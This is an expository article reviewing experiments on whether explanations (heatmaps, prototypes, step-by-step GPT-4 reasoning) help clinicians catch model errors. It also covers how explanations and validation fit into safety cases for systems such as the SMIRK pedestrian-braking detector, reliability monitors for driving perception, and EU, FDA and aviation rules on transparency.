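The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that chose between the two displays by asking its staff could easily have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy when the advice was correct.

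Marked regions led to better results than prototype images. But the experiment had no group that worked without advice and no group that received advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show that either kind of explanation is better than none.

### Step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include both comparisons. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis.

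One group worked without advice. GPT-4 gave a second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third group a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a fourth group a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Compared with no advice, the step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

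The step-by-step group was therefore 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only the diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasons, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 when it gave only the diagnosis. If the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, the extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. A remaining difference of 2.2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance, since the interval for the original difference ran from 0.3 to 14.2.

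Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the advice. Step-by-step reasons kept a significant advantage over the bare diagnosis in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. They then looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasons had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the advice might have made the most difference. Still, the benefit of the reasons themselves is less certain than the combined benefit of the advice and reasons.

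The paper also reports how often radiologists followed the advice, broken down by whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis GPT-4 ranked first.

| Diagnosis | Explanation | Followed: bare diagnosis | Followed: list of five | Followed: step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
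| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it much more often with the list than with step-by-step reasons, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the diagnosis alone.

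The step-by-step reasons made the most difference when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error. Radiologists then followed the advice in 94.0% of cases, compared with 81.2% when they saw only the diagnosis. If they had been checking the reasons closely, the errors might have caused more doubt. However, the cases in each row differ between formats, and GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, so one unusual case could change these figures considerably.

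GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. When a model is better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often can raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise mistakes. Radiologists who accepted all the step-by-step advice would have scored 80%. To do better than the model, they would have had to overrule its wrong diagnoses without rejecting too many right ones.

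The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the version of GPT-4 dated from February 2024. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, and those that remain might be harder to notice. The case descriptions also contained some of the evidence. In one case, the text mentioned a mass in the eye socket and many masses in the liver, so a radiologist could check much of GPT-4's reasoning without looking at the image. The results may therefore not apply to an X-ray without a description. The results also don't depend on whether the written reasons reflected how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

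### A heatmap that gives the fault away

People should catch mistakes most easily when a heatmap shows that the model is using the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2022 and 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

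Each participant received advice from ordinary models on three patients and from deliberately biased models on three others. About half also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

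Without advice, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| Advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have removed most of the harm.

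The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that the harm came mainly from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had expected the problem to be obvious, because the models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

These heatmaps were useful evidence about the models, and a clinician who understood them could have ignored the biased advice and kept an accuracy near 73%. To do that, clinicians had to notice that the marked area was outside the lungs, conclude that the advice was unreliable, and make the diagnosis without the tool, since a heatmap over the spine doesn't show that the patient is free of pneumonia.

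Radiologists might have done better, since they read X-rays more often than hospital clinicians. A warning might also have helped. When Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge a dog-breed classifier with a planted shortcut, only those who received both a warning and a concept explanation rejected it.

By these figures, even with heatmaps, clinicians would do better without a biased tool if the bias affected more than about a third of patients. This assumes that the tool helps them by 4.4 points on unaffected patients and harms them by 9.1 points on the rest.

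### Small gains for specialists

In two studies, specialists who already had the model's prediction gained little from an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The dermatologists first saw the images with only a predicted diagnosis, and later saw them again with a prediction, the skin features that supported it and the regions where those features appeared.

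The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. On 16 images, this is less than half an extra correct answer per person on average. The increase was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came in the later phase, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images twice. Giving half the dermatologists the explanations first could have separated the effect of the explanations from that of repetition.

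A plain heatmap leaves a dermatologist to guess what mattered in the marked area, as Chanda and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. An explanation that names the feature gives her something more specific to look for. If it mentions an irregular pigment network and there isn't one, she has a reason to doubt the prediction.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates another study as having a low risk of bias. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the heatmap added no significant improvement. The neurosurgeons did the three conditions in that order, so practice could have contributed to both increases.

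### Belief without detection

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods on 950 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person evaluated one method, on photographs of either birds or everyday objects. The methods were Grad-CAM; ProtoPNet; BagNet, a model whose built-in explanation is a heatmap; and ProtoTree, which uses prototypes in a series of yes-or-no decisions.

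In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted species or objects, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The table shows how often people believed the prediction.

| Images and method | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
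| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| Objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for one's existing beliefs. But the experiment had no group without explanations, because hiding the names would have left that group with nothing to judge. People may already have believed that computers are usually right. The results show that the explanations were poor at exposing wrong predictions, but not that they caused people to believe those predictions.

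A second task reduced this problem by showing people four possible answers, each with its own explanation. When the network had identified a bird correctly, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose the right answer 71.2% of the time. When the network was wrong, they chose the right answer only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

People were better at finding the network's own answer, which they picked out from the four heatmaps 53.6% of the time even when it was wrong. So the heatmaps gave people some information about which answer the network preferred, but little help in deciding whether that answer was right.

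*HIVE* may have been unfair to the prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid the numbers for how strongly each one matched, which is not how the models use prototypes. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations in *HIVE* because their early trials showed that the full versions were too much for people. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, and a single prediction could involve up to ten of them. A complete explanation may be accurate but too complicated to use.

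People still wanted explanations. They said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They also rated their own understanding of a method lower after seeing how they had done, and several had expected to do better.

### What could explain the different results?

One difference between explanations is whether people can check them against the image. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians diagnosed a rib fracture correctly 64% of the time when a box marked it, but 46% of the time when they saw a typical fracture in another patient. The box shows physicians where to look so they can see the fracture for themselves, while another patient's X-ray gives them much less help in finding it.

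This kind of check works better for confirming right advice than for rejecting wrong advice. For one patient in the experiment, who had a collapsed left lung, 93% of physicians gave the correct diagnosis when the advice was right, but only 19% did when the advice was pneumonia in the lower part of the same lung. Physicians who look where a wrong explanation points may find something ambiguous, and they still have to search elsewhere for the real problem.

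Expertise can help people with that search. In the same experiment, radiologists rated right advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while other physicians rated it 0.4 points more useful. Radiologists therefore seem to have been better at telling the two apart. Expertise also affected which type of explanation helped more. When the advice was right, marked regions helped non-radiologists more than prototype images did only if the tool reported high confidence. For radiologists, this was true only if it reported low confidence. The regions were also marked more precisely when confidence was high, so the reported confidence may not explain these differences.

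Professional training does not guarantee better decisions, though. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiography students and qualified radiographers, although the radiographers were more accurate in every condition. Some of the radiographers had only recently qualified, and all participants used their own devices instead of clinical screens.

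How often a tool is wrong affects people's average accuracy even if their behaviour stays the same. Suppose a tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, and physicians respond as they did in the Johns Hopkins experiment. In 1,000 cases, the tool would give correct advice in 980, and physicians would diagnose about 74 more of these correctly with marked regions than with prototype images. They would misdiagnose about 15 of the other 20 with either explanation. A study that reports only overall accuracy would show a large benefit from marked regions, but not that physicians missed most of the tool's errors.

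People may also behave differently when errors are rare. In the Michigan experiment, half of the AI advice participants received was biased. A radiologist whose tool is wrong twice in 100 cases has fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like, and more reason to expect the next diagnosis to be right. Experiments with high error rates may therefore overstate how often people catch mistakes at work.

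People also need time to check an explanation. In the eye-tracking experiment by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system or the lesion was complex, which suggests that these cases took more effort. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, so their radiologists could work through nearly 200 words of reasoning for each case. A radiologist with a long queue may read only the diagnosis. Marked regions could be more practical in that situation because they take less time, but the radiologist may need that time to notice a mistake.

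## What can explanations add to the case that a system is safe?

People miss too many of a model's mistakes, with or without explanations, to be the only protection. The developers of a safety-critical system therefore write a safety case to justify the remaining risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians on country roads". Evidence is facts a reviewer can check, such as test results. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim.

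Engineers first identify hazards, the ways the system could cause harm. They then break the overall claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims about each hazard, and keep dividing those claims until evidence can support each one directly.

In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) separate risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument shows how the design reduces a hazard, and a confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument. An emergency brake belongs in the risk argument because it can prevent a collision. A heatmap made during development can't do that, but it may give reviewers reason to expect the test results to hold on other roads. Most explanations of decisions about images therefore belong in the confidence argument.

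### A safety case for a braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers say nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They kept the operating conditions simple: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

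When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes if the detection passes every check.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is more likely to die, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to intervene in ghost braking.

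The team built the case by following AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, each ending with an argument, and calls for 34 documents and other items in all.

| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assigned both hazards to the pedestrian-recognition component | Suggest hazards that nobody has listed |
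| Requirements | Set limits on misses, false detections and position errors | Suggest a requirement about the evidence used |
| Data | Simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes | Reveal shortcuts in the scenes |
| Learning | Trained the detector and tested it during development | Help to find the cause of errors |
| Verification | Had other engineers test it on 208,884 new images | Show which groups to test separately |
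| Deployment | Tested the whole system in 38 driving scenarios and logged its weaknesses | Support warnings and investigations |

The third column is hypothetical because SMIRK's models give no explanations. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS's safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, so AMLAS doesn't need explanations.

In the final driving tests, SMIRK braked as soon as it should have in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked for the shapes. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away, too close for even perfect recognition to prevent a collision. No explanation of the detector would have revealed this problem.

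The image tests show what the anomaly detector contributed:

| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

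The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem, but it also rejected real people, so the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but for the sequences they compare the result with a limit of 3%. The requirement as written allows only 1%, so SMIRK did not meet it.

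Nearly all the additional misses were images of men. The anomaly detector raised the number of missed images of men from 54 to 2,600, but of women only from 74 to 87. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers. Men in ordinary clothes had caused no such problem in an earlier test. The anomaly detector probably rejected the worker because of his unusual appearance, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to protect people on roads. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection would stop it from braking for him.

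### Where explanations could enter the case

The anomaly detector's errors would be fairly easy to explain. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an image if the average squared error is above 0.004:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

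where $x_i$ is one of the $n$ values in the original image and $x'_i$ is the rebuilt value. Each term is exactly what one value contributed to the error, so a heatmap of these terms needs no baseline. Suppose the worker's image has an error of 0.005, of which 0.003 comes from his jacket. The developers would then have good reason to add people in work clothes to the training data and repeat the test. The heatmap would not show why the network rebuilds the jacket badly, but they may not need to know that.

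Explanations could also help the team check the training data. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so almost every training image showed either a pedestrian or an empty road. Borg and colleagues found that the detector needed some images of cylinders to learn to tell people from simple shapes. Without them, it could succeed by treating anything on the road as a pedestrian. A series of images in which a person gradually turns into a cone would be more useful for exposing this shortcut than a heatmap, which would mark the person whether or not the detector relied on it.

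An explanation may suggest a new hazard. If counterfactual images showed that the detector relies on the contrast between clothes and background, the team should test it on a person in green in front of a green field. A simulator can easily render the same scene again with only the clothes changed. Any claim that the detector recognises people whatever they wear should then be based on its results on these paired images, not on the counterfactuals that prompted the test.

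Some explanation methods are too slow to use while the car is driving. SMIRK's detector takes about 22 milliseconds per image, so a method that runs it on 1,000 masked copies of an image would take about 22 seconds, when the car is less than four seconds from a collision. A warning has to come from something faster, such as the anomaly detector, and the car has to act on it automatically.

Some driving systems describe their actions in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of SimLingo, a simulated driving system that combines vision, language and control. The paper includes SimLingo's commentary on the traffic among the functions that could fail. This is sensible, because passengers might feel safe if the commentary mentions a cyclist, even if the steering doesn't take the cyclist into account.

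After an accident, investigators would first need a record of each component's output. If SMIRK failed to brake, they could tell from the record whether the radar, the detector, the anomaly detector or the rules were responsible. They could then use an explanation method on the component that failed, provided the record also included the image and the exact software version.

### Should explanations or validation carry the weight?

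Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli argue in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that explanations can serve as safety evidence. Engineers normally check software against a specification, but a learned model has no complete specification, and nobody can read its rules. Experts can, however, compare an explanation with their knowledge of the task. The paper demonstrates this on a system that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator, and uses the results in a safety argument. It concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to establish safety.

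Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues are more sceptical. In a 2021 article, they call explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients, because current methods can't show whether a particular decision is right. They recommend thorough validation, where developers built the model and elsewhere, and oppose making explainability a condition for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also cautions against such a requirement, since for a black-box model it would in practice mean relying on post hoc explanations.

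The two positions are closer than they seem, because Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a doctor at the bedside, while Jia and colleagues are concerned with engineers and assessors who study the whole model. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. How much a safety case may rely on explanations remains in dispute.

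The evidence favours sceptics who doubt that explanations help people judge individual decisions. Clinicians still followed much of the biased advice when heatmaps highlighted clearly irrelevant areas, and even an alert reader can't tell from a faithful heatmap whether the diagnosis is correct. Validation measures errors directly. Tests of SMIRK, for example, revealed the missed construction worker without using any explanations.

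Validation can miss a failure that affects one group if nobody measures that group separately. SMIRK's overall miss rate was well within its limit, and the team found the problem only because it also reported results for separate groups. Choosing those groups can be harder in medicine. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, and a network finds all 900 who have a chest tube to treat it but only 40 of the 100 who don't. Its overall detection rate is 94%, and other hospitals with the same mix of patients would report the same figure. If doctors use the network to find untreated patients, it will miss 60% of them.

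A heatmap that marks the tube could lead someone to count these groups separately. The resulting figure of 40% is much stronger evidence than the heatmap. The developers should count the groups even if no heatmap marks a tube, because failing to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit criticisms of explainable AI and defend its use in medicine. They argue that clinical validation alone can't keep people in control of medical AI systems. Their argument is a good reason to continue research on explanations, but it doesn't make current methods more reliable.

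The safety case should therefore rest mainly on validation, with explanations used to decide what to validate. A reviewer can check this by removing every explanation from the case. If the main claims still have enough support, the explanations did no harm and may have improved the tests. If a claim no longer has enough support, the developers need an experiment to replace the explanation.

### Explaining when a detector is unreliable

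An engineer may be able to explain when a detector fails without explaining how it reaches its decisions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that does this with readable rules. It records the weather, street type, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. It learns from past errors which combinations of these conditions are present when the detector tends to miss objects.

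The monitor groups similar conditions around a typical example called a prototype. The degree to which new conditions $o$ belong to the group with prototype $p$ is

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o-p\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the group is spread. Conditions identical to the prototype have a degree of 1, and conditions at a distance of $\sigma$ have a degree of 0.5. The word "fuzzy" in the monitor's name refers to this gradual membership. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable.

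Salvi and colleagues tested the monitor with YOLOv5x6, a general object detector, on driving photographs from the public BDD100K collection, using 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The monitor found ten groups and labelled two of them unreliable. The prototype of one was a dark city street on a clear night, and the other's was a city street on an overcast day, with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. The researchers excluded both groups from the permitted operating conditions, which left 87% of the validation images.

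They then built a safety case for a car that comes up behind a stopped vehicle. They estimated a miss rate of 23% per image in the permitted conditions and assumed that the car, travelling at 40 km/h, meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 times an hour. If every missed image led to a crash, there would be about 18 crashes an hour. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since their tracking software can bridge several misses in a row. But the researchers set no acceptable limit, so the case shows how to organise the evidence, not that the car is safe.

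They also tested whether the monitor could give warnings while the car is driving, and compared it with four alternatives. The table gives results as percentages of the validation images within the permitted conditions. A hazardous miss is one that could cause a collision with a stopped car. A needless warning is one given when there is no error of the type in question.

| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | Needless warnings | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Needless warnings about hazards |
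|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the car needlessly, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never gave a warning would have been just as safe and caused no interruptions. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but it gave needless warnings on more than three quarters of the images, so the car could hardly have driven.

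Salvi and colleagues nevertheless report that their monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the car available. They attribute its low gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions. This explanation is not convincing for ordinary misses, which still affected about 41% of the images. The test for hazardous misses was very small, with only about 11 such images.

The comparison also has an unexplained inconsistency. The detector's errors don't depend on the monitor, so caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor. In the table, the total for all misses ranges from 39.6% to 47.5%.

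Even so, an explanation of reliability has an advantage over an explanation of a decision, because anyone with labelled images can test it by counting errors. Testing the rule that a detector is unreliable on dark streets, for example, does not require choosing a baseline or working out what the network computed. But such a rule covers only conditions that someone recorded. A monitor with data on weather and contrast but not on what people are wearing would miss SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. The rule also does not show what evidence the detector uses, so a detector that relies on the stripes of a crossing could still look reliable in every kind of weather.

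### What the rules require

As of October 2026, the main rules for these systems are much clearer about requiring companies to inform users than about requiring anyone to explain a model's inner workings. A company can state a model's error rate, intended task and known weaknesses without knowing how the model reaches a decision.

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and known circumstances that could create a risk. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical ability to provide information that helps explain the output. The article doesn't require any particular explanation method, such as a heatmap.

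Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but the experiments with clinicians suggest that adding a heatmap alone would not make oversight effective.

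Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. If a university uses cameras to detect cheating and a student fails an exam because of the system's output, the student can ask the university for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this explains the university's decision, it could describe what the camera recorded and who reviewed it without describing the network's features.

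The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act. These include emergency patient triage but not ordinary X-ray classifiers, which are high-risk under the rules for regulated products instead. If such a classifier missed a patient's pneumonia, the patient would therefore usually have to rely on other laws.

These duties are not yet fully in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 provides a separate right, but it also applies only if a system counts as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply Articles 13 and 14 directly to cars and aircraft, but leaves them to be taken into account in future vehicle and aviation rules.

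The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices in June 2024. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for models that nobody can explain. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 similarly recommends telling users about a model's inputs, performance and limitations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* noted in 2021 that many of the AI devices the FDA had authorised were black boxes.

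The main international document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for manufacturers published in December 2024. Loba and colleagues cite its requirements to support their view that a manufacturer must make a coherent safety argument, not just collect test reports. Explanations can be part of that argument, but the specification doesn't require any particular explanation method.

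The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for explanations of the model itself. Its concept paper of March 2024 separates the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and what each group needs, and document the methods that provide it. EASA also asks for monitoring of whether the system is still within its operating conditions, and for recordings that investigators can use. The paper is non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.
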